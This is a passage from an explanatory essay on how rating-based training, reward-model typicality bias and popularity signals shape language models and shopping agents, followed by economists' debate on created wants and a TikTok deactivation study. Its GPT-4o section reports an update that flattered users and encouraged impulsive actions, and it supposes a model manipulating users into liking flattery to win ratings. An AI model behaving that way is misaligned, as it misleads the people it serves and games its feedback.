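Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) measured the first effect in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using OLMo, a language model whose entire training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products appeared in its 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they showed pairs of these names to two versions of OLMo and asked which of the two was more popular. The number of mentions had a correlation of 0.80 with the larger version's ranking and 0.76 with Wikipedia page views.

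Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure in training, more than popularity in the world, shapes what the model treats as popular. Their figures support only part of this. They took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned names of each type, and almost any measure of fame would separate those groups. Within the groups, the larger model's ranking correlated with mentions at 0.51 for the most-mentioned names and 0.31 for the least-mentioned. They report correlations only with the number of mentions, so their results don't show whether the model's ranking would match page views just as well.

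People write about things they dislike as well as things they enjoy. A model trained only to predict text has no separate measure of approval. Developers get one from ratings.

### Turning comparisons into scores

In a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers one of two answers depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If 52 of every 100 raters prefer the first answer, the gap is ln(52/48), or about 0.08. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters are nearly indifferent, or 52 strongly prefer the first answer and 48 strongly prefer the second.

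Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generative model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generative model gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability before this training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

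$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Because the formula divides the score by $\beta$, a small $\beta$ turns a tiny gap in scores into a large gap in how often the model gives each answer.

### How 52 percent becomes 95 percent

Training on ratings often makes a model's answers less varied, which researchers call *mode collapse*. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They suppose that the score adds a bonus for typicality to an answer's true usefulness:

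$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The model before training on ratings has learned from a vast amount of text, so the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how typical the answer is. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the previous formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

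Suppose people ask a model for the first line of a love song, and it can offer three equally good lines. Before training on ratings, it gives a familiar line 50 percent of the time, a less familiar one 30 percent and an unusual one 20 percent. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a rater who compares the familiar line with the unusual one picks the familiar line 52 percent of the time, a bias most developers would never notice. The table shows how often the trained model gives each line.

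| | Familiar line | Less familiar line | Unusual line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After, with β = 0.05 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| After, with β = 0.02 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

People preferred the unusual line to the familiar one in nearly half of the judgements, but the model in the last row gives it to 4 users in a thousand. The folk fans lost out in a similar way when the music service gave each listener what that listener most probably wanted.

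Optimization also amplifies small differences in quality. With $\beta$ at 0.05, if unbiased raters preferred the unusual line by only 53 to 47, it would appear as often as the familiar one. Typicality bias therefore matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, stories and songs.

### Whether people prefer the typical answer

Zhang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage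 points.

This is good evidence that raters favour answers to which a model assigns high probability, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful.

The estimates also can't be inserted directly into the formula for the trained model. *Verbalized Sampling* measures typicality in HelpSteer as an average per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 100-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the sum. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the exponent is then about 1.1, a mild sharpening, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 12.4. For a five-token answer, the exponent is about 3.3. The measured bias could therefore better explain why a model keeps choosing the same name for a character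 than why whole stories resemble one another.

Other causes probably contribute to the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data. The model had simply learned from examples that resembled one another. Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. One account in the same paper is that imitating good answers preserves variety and training on preferences reduces it, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports a reduction at every stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can leave a model's output more varied than the text it should match.

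That paper also cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Both results can hold because readers judge each story on its own and can't tell from one story how much it resembles the others. If developers train on such ratings, they will get stories that readers rate more highly, but they may never learn that readers would also have liked some variety.

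### How alike different models are

If several companies train on similar text and similar ratings, switching to another company's model may not bring much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. It compared answers using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For 79 percent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

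Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which raises these numbers. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity.

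The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe a large group of answers about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers contained a river, and the rest used many different images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study compares the models with people, who have called time a river since antiquity, so these results don't show whether the models have narrowed human taste or reproduced it.

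Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of several hundred answers, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models matched the average human rating less well when the answers were about equally good or when raters disagreed. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since any correlation tends to fall when the things being compared hardly differ. But it is still a problem for reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards the higher-scoring answer even if the difference in scores is mostly noise.

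### The update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and in some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

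OpenAI relied on users' approval when it decided to release the new version. Before a launch, it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they use the product. The users who tried this version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no test for flattery, and it sided with the users. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

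Users clicked in private, so they weren't following a crowd. But training combined their approval, and the style that many of them rewarded reached everyone who used the model, including people who would have preferred a blunt answer.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user enjoys a flattering answer but later regrets the decision it led to. It would help less when a user comes to like being flattered, and a model that can cause this change could earn high long-term ratings for doing so.

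### Which brands come to mind

People also ask language models what to buy. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 Italian shopping questions to three AI search engines, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people searched for it on Google. When the engines used web search, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search didn't weaken the tendency to favor popular brands, since a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without it and 0.89 more with it.

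Popular brands may be better, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. On average, this page ranked 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. With the same invented product name, the page ranked 0.19 positions higher even under a little-known real brand than under an invented one. But a well-known brand did not do significantly better than a little-known one. Rewriting the page in a more persuasive style, without adding facts, raised it by only about 0.02 positions.

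Together, the two studies suggest that popularity mainly affects which brands a model mentions, much as download counts in Music Lab mainly affected which songs people played. In the travel questions, GPT's first web search already named 45 percent of the most popular brands that it went on to mention, but only 7 percent of the least popular ones. Once a model has several real brands to compare, greater fame seems to add little. The penalty for an invented name is harder to interpret. It could keep a good new company out of the market, but a careful human shopper might also hesitate over a brand with no history.

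*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a similar tie-breaking effect in skin care. Three models recommended the well-known brands every time when all products had the same specifications, but a rival's lead of less than 0.1 stars was enough to remove that advantage. A preference for famous names can also cause errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tended to pick a popular wrong answer over a less popular correct one.

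This evidence does not show that language models are worse than the recommenders they may replace, and *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which they favoured popular items less than traditional recommenders did. Language models can also use a description of the customer. When Monaco and colleagues added three sentences about the buyer's situation and attitude to price, the link between popularity and mentions weakened by 9 to 18 percent, though the smallest of these changes could be due to chance. It makes sense for popularity to count for less when a model has more information about the customer, because sales figures are only indirect evidence of what one customer wants.

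### Agents that make the purchase

AI agents can now complete the purchase as well. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) points to new standards, such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol of 2025 and the Universal Commerce Protocol of 2026, that let assistants find products, negotiate and pay with little human involvement. When an agent buys on its own, the customer may never see the alternatives they could have looked at if it had only recommended a product.

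For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop with eight products on a page. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and asked three AI models to choose something suitable for a typical person. The table shows how such changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The review row is calculated from their estimates.

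| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

An agent can reasonably prefer products with better ratings and more reviews, but it is much harder to justify preferring a product because of its position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it appeared in the middle of the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini favoured the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. Updates can also change these biases, as when one switched Gemini's preference from the bottom row to the top. The figures for these 2025 models may therefore be a poor guide to the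 agents people use now, although the same method would still work for testing them.

Sellers can write some popularity signals themselves. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence, or cue, to the description of one product. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it half the time. The cues included "A popular choice", a claim to be the best-selling model with over 100,000 customers, expert endorsements and warnings of low stock. For each of six cues, the models chose the product with the cue at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase that cancelled a cue's effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. At the top of that range, an agent would be equally likely to choose a $100 pair of headphones or the same pair with the cue at $121.40.

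The measurement has to account for a bias towards whichever product the model sees first. If the order were balanced, a model that always chose the first product would pick each one half of the time and appear indifferent between them. Buecheler and colleagues controlled for this by varying the order and which product had the claim. They did not test whether the models could tell true claims from false ones, and the models could not have checked the claims using the information on the page.

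A sales claim can be useful to an agent only as evidence of what its user would like, because the agent doesn't enjoy the headphones itself or talk about them with friends. A false claim is worthless as evidence, but it costs the seller almost nothing. In *Incumbent Advantage*, invented clinical evidence was enough to overcome a famous brand's lead. A measure of each brand's payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 when every brand used the same optimization strategy, but brands that didn't use it when others did got no recommendations. The bands were in the same position with fake downloads. Agents may also follow one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes evidence that they revise their choices when they are unsure and other agents seem confident. If a shop counts agents' purchases towards its best-seller badge, the badge will partly reflect how agents responded to earlier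 badges.

### When the supply changes too

A music service that has neglected song B can still play it to a few listeners and find out that they like it, and fans can still search for it. When a generative model stops producing unusual lines, those lines may not exist for anyone to find. In the last row of the love-song table, a thousand answers contain about four unusual lines, so developers who collect their next comparisons from the model's own answers would learn almost nothing about whether people like such lines.

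Reading the model's answers could also change what raters find typical, and so how they judge new answers. Suppose developers start from the model that gives the familiar line 78 percent of the time and train it again with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If raters have by then read so much of its writing that it defines what feels typical to them, the familiar line's share rises to 99 percent. This assumes that raters' sense of the typical follows the model's output completely, which is surely too strong, but research on mere exposure gives some reason to expect a shift in that direction.

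Different prompts can sometimes recover the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked for five jokes at once, along with the probability of each. People who compared pairs of these jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) gave them an average of 3.01, compared with 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by asking for something original or telling the model to write as a poet, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Developers could build such requests into their products. Otherwise, only users who suspect they are getting the standard answer will think to ask for another.

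It is also becoming harder to find out what people would write without these models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect metaphors from people online and compare their variety with that of the models' metaphors. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the submissions as a baseline.

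## Whether satisfying a created want makes people better off: the economists' debate

Developers of recommenders and generative models usually count it a success when people choose what the system offers, even if the system helped create the want. Economists argued decades earlier about the same problem with factories and advertising agencies.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the assumption that producing ever more goods makes a rich country better off because people want those goods. Galbraith argued that production itself creates many of these wants, and called this the *dependence effect*. It happens passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising, on which American firms spent about ten billion dollars in 1956.

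Galbraith imagined a man to whom demons gave a new passion every morning, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for orange squash. He agreed that it would be good to find the man these things, however odd the source of his desires. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy his passions only stirred the demons up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. In another example, a campaigner begs for money for hospital beds while the town doctor keeps the beds full by knocking down pedestrians with his car.

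The doctor example is more useful because it separates two comparisons. A pedestrian with a broken leg is far better off in a hospital bed than lying in the road, but worse off than if the doctor had never hit him. Galbraith was right that people's eagerness for a product is weak evidence that they gained from having the want created and then satisfied. But he also claimed that wants can't be urgent if someone had to contrive them, and the broken leg is a counterexample because the doctor caused an urgent need for treatment.

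In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) disputed this stronger claim. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn to want nearly everything by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If a want were unimportant because production had created it, literature, music and painting would be unimportant too.

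This seems decisive against the idea that created wants don't matter, and it applies to the false-chart listener's love of song A as much as to anyone's love of Jane Austen. But Galbraith formally concluded only that we can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one, and that their welfare may be the same. That conclusion is compatible with some created wants, such as a taste for Austen, being well worth satisfying.

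### Wants made by the seller who profits

A seller who creates a want in order to profit from it is a harder case than Hayek's sympathetic examples of teachers and novelists. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. But he argued that no producer can, because each competes with all the others and consumers still choose among their offers. Even if someone faced pressure from only one producer, Hayek thought, the much more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset it.

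This defence doesn't cover a false chart, because the example of other consumers is faked. The listener thought she was learning from thousands of people like her. Competition between the bands didn't protect her either, since they all appeared on the same chart. Whoever controls a chart can have a large influence without determining anyone's wants. On Music Lab's sorted list, for example, visitors were far more likely to play the top song than an average one.

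Hayek's reply works well for tastes that people pass on to one another and fairly well for one advertiser among many, but it is much weaker for a service that ranks all the songs and earns more from some than from others. Even there, a want created for profit can be worth satisfying. A shopkeeper who talks a customer into buying a jazz record just to make a sale may give him thirty years of pleasure. But the shopkeeper would have recommended whatever earned the most, so the sale is little evidence that jazz suited the customer better than something else.

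### Fixed tastes and growing skill

George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, denied that economists need to talk about changing tastes at all. On their account, people don't want recordings for their own sake. They use recordings, time and skill to produce something they do want, music appreciation. The amount that a person produces in period $j$ depends on the time spent listening, $t_j$, and on a stock of skill, $S_j$, which grows with past appreciation and with education, $E_j$:

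$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Suppose an hour of the listener's time is worth $10. On the first day, an hour with song A gives her 2 units of appreciation, at a cost of $5 each. A month later she knows the words and notices the harmonies, so an hour gives her 5 units at $2 each. She listens more because appreciation has become cheaper, just as she might eat more strawberries in June when their price falls. Her taste for appreciation hasn't changed.

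Harmful habits work the other way in this theory. Past heroin use reduces the stock of "euphoric capital", so a user needs more heroin to produce the same euphoria, and may keep taking more while enjoying it less. Similarly, the listener's play counts could rise because each hour with song A gives her more than it used to, or because she needs more hours to get the same pleasure.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way, directly opposing Galbraith. A buyer who pays $p$ for a product and gets $g$ units of what she really wants from it pays an effective price of $p/g$ per unit. Advertising raises her estimate of $g$, "correctly or incorrectly", so she buys more without any change in taste.

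Whether the buyer is correct matters a great deal for welfare, though it may not matter for predicting sales. The false chart made the listener expect more from song A on the first day, and a month of listening then made her get more from it. Stigler and Becker's formula can represent both as a fall in price, but only the second benefits her. Keeping tastes fixed therefore only restates Galbraith's question about what people gained as a question about whether $g$ really rose.

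An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in capital that serve constant tastes nobody can observe. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly and defend it as the more fruitful way to explain behaviour. That is a fair defence of a tool for prediction, but the listener can be better off by the standard of her permanent taste only if she actually has one.

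### Why a shared song can beat a better one

If a listener's skill makes music more enjoyable, it is unfair to compare a song she has played for a month with one she has never heard. Adler, whose theory of stardom dates from 1985, similarly argues that a valid comparison of two artists' talents has to hold constant how much the consumer knows about each. Most people know far more about the stars, so they conclude that other artists are less talented. The stars' success therefore produces a ranking of "pseudo-talent" that seems to justify their success.

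In Adler's model, chance can determine which of several equally talented artists becomes a star. People start with artists at random, one artist happens to get more fans, and others switch to that artist so they can share their knowledge with more people. Artists also try to create this early lead themselves, for example by buying copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen had argued instead that because recordings let everyone hear the best performer cheaply, slightly greater talent can bring far greater success. Popularity is a good guide to talent in Rosen's account, but in Adler's it is a good guide mainly to what other people will be talking about.

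Suppose that after a month's practice with either song, song A would be worth 5 to the listener and song B would be worth 6. Sharing a song with other people adds 4. Because of the false chart, everyone now knows A and nobody knows B. She gets 9 from A and would get only 6 from B, so she is right to stay with A. Even if concert tickets for B's band were 2 cheaper, she would do better to see A's band. But if the chart had put B first, she and everyone else would be getting 10.

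The listener's want for song A is created, but it is sincere and well worth satisfying. It still doesn't show that A was the better song to promote. Adler concludes that such a market has a barrier to entry, since an equally talented newcomer can't win an audience even by charging less, and that there are theoretical grounds for governments to control stars' prices. Musicians who give up because the crowd went elsewhere also lose the enjoyment of making music. The star doesn't gain that enjoyment, and listeners' preferences don't reflect the loss. Some concentration is still worth having, because if everyone followed a different artist there would be no common culture.

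### Worth 4 before and 10 after

A welfare standard specifies whose preferences, and at what time, determine whether someone is better off. Suppose a lamp costs 7. A shopper values it at 4 before a promotion, so she wouldn't buy it, and at 10 afterward, so she does. The purchase leaves her 3 worse off by her earlier preferences and 3 better off by her later ones.

The promotion changes whether she buys the lamp only if the price is between 4 and 10, and at those prices the two standards disagree about whether she gains. At a price of 3 she gains by both standards, but she would have bought the lamp without the promotion. At 12 she wouldn't buy it even with the promotion. Counting only purchases that are good by both standards therefore doesn't help, at least when the alternative is to buy nothing, because that rule would approve every sale except those the promotion caused.

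Before choosing between the standards, we should ask what the promotion did. If the shopper learned a fact from it, such as that the lamp uses very little electricity, 10 is a better measure than the earlier, mistaken figure. If she came to believe something false, 10 is the mistake. If the lamp became worth more to her because her friends now admire it, she gains a real benefit for as long as they do. We have to choose between her earlier and later tastes only if she has come to like the lamp more with no new facts and no change in what it does for her. The samples and charts in a real promotion may have several of these effects at once.

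Bowles's test for a changed preference offers a partial check. The preference must still explain what people do away from the institution that produced it. If she would pay 10 only while in the shop with the music playing, her later "preference" is a poor guide to what the lamp will be worth to her at home. If she would still pay 10 a month later, in another town, it's hard to dismiss the preference as a passing effect of the shop. But passing this test doesn't show that her new taste should count for more than her old one.

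### Advertising that both standards condemn

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman studied advertising that changes tastes. They concluded that the market produces too much of it, even judged by the tastes people have afterwards and even if the seller's profits count as a benefit. Their criticism therefore doesn't depend on choosing whether to judge by people's tastes before or after the advertising.

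Suppose a seller has 1,000 regular customers who pay 7 for lamps that cost 5 to make. A campaign costing 900 would let the seller raise the price to 8, keep all the regulars, and sell to 50 new buyers, who valued a lamp at 6.50 before the campaign and value it at 8 afterward. The seller takes an extra 1,000 from the regulars and makes 150 on the new buyers, so profit rises by 250 after paying for the campaign. But the 1,000 is a transfer from customers to the seller. Judged by the new buyers' later tastes, the additional lamps are worth 150 more than they cost to make, so the net loss after subtracting the cost of the campaign is 750. Judged by their earlier tastes, the lamps are worth only 75 more than they cost to make, so the net loss is 825.

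For a small campaign, the change in total welfare is roughly

$$\Delta W \approx \Delta \Pi - Q\,\Delta P$$

where $\Delta \Pi$ is the change in profit, $Q$ the quantity sold beforehand and $\Delta P$ the rise in price. The standards disagree only about the new buyers, who matter little in a small campaign compared with the higher price for everyone else. A seller who maximizes profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. At that point $\Delta \Pi$ is zero, so if the last bit of advertising raised the price at all, it did more harm than good.

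Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that this analysis fails with more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who bought the product before the advertising would also value it most afterwards. Suppose a single lamp is worth 8 to Ann and 6 to Ben, and Ann buys it for 7. Advertising then raises its worth to Ben to 12, the price rises to 9, and Ben buys it instead. Dixit and Norman's calculation shows no gain, since the number of lamps sold is the same. By the later tastes, however, the lamp has moved from someone who values it at 8 to someone who values it at 12, a gain of 4. Shapiro is right that this gain exists, but it depends on using the later tastes, since by the earlier ones the move is a loss of 2.

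Franklin Fisher and John McGowan replied differently, arguing that buyers may value the prestige an advertised product brings. Suppose a regular customer used to pay 7 for a lamp worth 8 to her, and now pays 8 for one worth 10. Dixit and Norman count only the higher price, so she loses 1. But if the advertising made the lamp more impressive to own, her gain has risen from 1 to 2. In 1993, Becker and Kevin Murphy built on this idea with a theory that treats advertising as a good people consume together with the product, and again holds tastes fixed. On this view, a monopolist may well advertise too little.

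The dispute depends on whether the advertising changed what the lamp does for the customer or only changed her taste. If other people now admire the lamp, it does more for her, and comparing 1 with 2 makes sense. If only her taste has changed, the two numbers measure satisfaction by different standards, so we can't subtract one from the other to find out whether she gained. Dixit and Norman's result also matters less for music services with a flat monthly fee, because promoting a song doesn't raise its price. The listener's main loss is the time she could have spent on other songs.

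### Getting used to things, and choosing to change

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker looked for a way to judge a whole series of changes in taste. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he calls people's preferences adaptive if they tend to favour what those people are used to. Suppose someone listens only to pop and would hate an evening of traditional folk. She tries folk-pop and prefers it. Once she is used to folk-pop, she prefers traditional folk and switches again. She welcomed each step when she took it, though she would have refused to go straight from pop to traditional folk. Von Weizsäcker showed that, under certain conditions, a person with adaptive preferences can't return to where she started through a series of steps that she welcomes at the time. We can then treat the steps as progress, even though her tastes changed.

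A listener without adaptive preferences might tire of pop and prefer folk, then tire of folk and prefer pop, and keep switching forever while welcoming each change. Galbraith compared people who praise production for satisfying the wants it creates to someone applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. Von Weizsäcker showed that such an endless cycle is impossible if preferences are adaptive.

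It doesn't settle the case of the lamp or the false chart. The shopper without a lamp would rather keep her money, while the shopper who has grown fond of it would rather keep the lamp. Similarly, a listener used to song A may prefer it, but she might have preferred song B if she had grown used to that instead. Adaptive preferences make both outcomes stable but don't show which is better.

People sometimes know that a choice will change them. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman model a person who chooses which outlook to adopt, and who judges future outcomes partly by her present outlook and partly by the one she expects to have. They call the weight on the future outlook mindset flexibility. If we write it as $\lambda$ and apply it to the lamp, the shopper's valuation is

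$$4(1-\lambda) + 10\lambda$$

The lamp is worth 5.50 to her if $\lambda$ is 0.25, so she refuses it, and 8.50 if $\lambda$ is 0.75, so she buys it. She breaks even when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

This theory describes what people do, and showing that they are right to do it takes a further argument. Still, there is a case for letting a person set the weights herself when she knows how her tastes will change. Someone who spends a winter learning to enjoy opera has accepted the change in advance. The false-chart listener decided only to play a song, not to become a fan, and she did so on false information. Derek Parfit, Jon Elster and other philosophers have examined more closely how the origin of a taste affects how much it should count.

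### What a choice leaves out

All these standards judge one person's purchase against her own tastes. When other people's choices also affect her, her purchase can be an inaccurate measure of her gain even if her tastes never change. For example, three office workers might have colleagues who all watch the same television series. The table shows how each worker feels, compared with how they would feel if the series didn't exist.

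| | Watching it | Not watching while colleagues do | Payment needed to give it up | Gain from its existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Second worker | 3 | −5 | 8 | 3 |
| Third worker | −2 | −10 | 8 | −2 |

The first worker loves the series and the lunchtime talk about it. The second likes it a little but mostly watches to avoid sitting in silence at lunch. The third finds it tedious and would be glad if it had never been made. All three would demand the same payment to stop watching, so their choices look identical. An economist who treated that payment as the value of the series to each worker would be right only about the first.

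The reason is that a person who decides alone can choose only whether to watch the series when her colleagues do, not whether the series exists. The third worker is like the pedestrian who gratefully accepts the hospital bed.

### The TikTok experiment

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both comparisons for TikTok and Instagram. Let $u(1,X)$ be the benefit to someone who uses a platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ the benefit to someone who doesn't. If nobody uses it, everyone gets zero. For a free platform, a user's two surpluses are

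$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

$$\text{product market surplus} = u(1,X) - u(0,0) = u(1,X)$$

The individual surplus corresponds to the fourth column of the table above, and the product market surplus to the fifth. A person is in a *product market trap* if their individual surplus is positive and their product market surplus is negative.

The researchers recruited American college students online in the summer of 2023. As Bursztyn and colleagues describe in the 2024 version of the paper, active users answered three sets of questions about giving up their account for four weeks:

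1. How much would they need to be paid to deactivate it while everyone else stayed?
2. How much would they need if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate, for pay?
3. Would they prefer that all participating students, themselves included, deactivated or stayed, and how much money would they give up to get their way?

The questions had real stakes. The students knew a computer would set the payment at random, and that anyone selected would take part only if they had accepted a price below it, so they couldn't gain by exaggerating. In the third set of questions, a student who wanted everyone off the platform had to turn down money offered for keeping it. The table gives the average values, which are negative where people would pay to be rid of the platform.

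| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users, when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users, for the platform's presence on campus | −$24 | −$6 |
| Non-users, for the platform's presence on campus | −$65 | −$39 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

On the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok is worth $55 to the average user in the sample. Its value is negative on the measure that compares it with a campus without TikTok. Subtracting the first value from the second gives −$79, the implied value of being the only student without TikTok. The result for Instagram is less clear-cut, since the median user valued having it on campus at $10.

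### How far to trust the result

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether students simply dislike technology companies, or other people staring at their phones, by running the same experiment with map and navigation apps, which hardly anyone feels left out for lacking. Students put a large positive value on everyone having those apps. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out. Some mentioned addiction, which is a separate problem from other people's choices.

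The averages may not hold for students in general. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among the Instagram users, 57 percent of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who refused, which is still a large share.

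The mass deactivation also never happened. The researchers had said they would run it if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, but they never recruited enough. Participants in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance that it would happen at about 45 percent, so they seem to have taken the question seriously. Still, nobody has observed whether students on a campus without TikTok are happier.

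The evidence for a trap in the full sense, where users wish the product had never existed, is weaker for TikTok than the dollar figures suggest. When the researchers asked, with no money involved, whether people would rather live in a world without the platform, only 33 percent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. Yet 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week break across their campus. Perhaps many of them would welcome a month off with their classmates and still want the app to exist.

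The second row of the table also shows why students can't easily solve the problem by agreeing to quit together. Once their classmates had been asked to leave TikTok, the average user would still have wanted $39 to stay away, so many would be tempted to break the agreement. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy being among the few with access to new trends. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by joining whatever the others do, and all end up worse off.

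### Making it worse to be without

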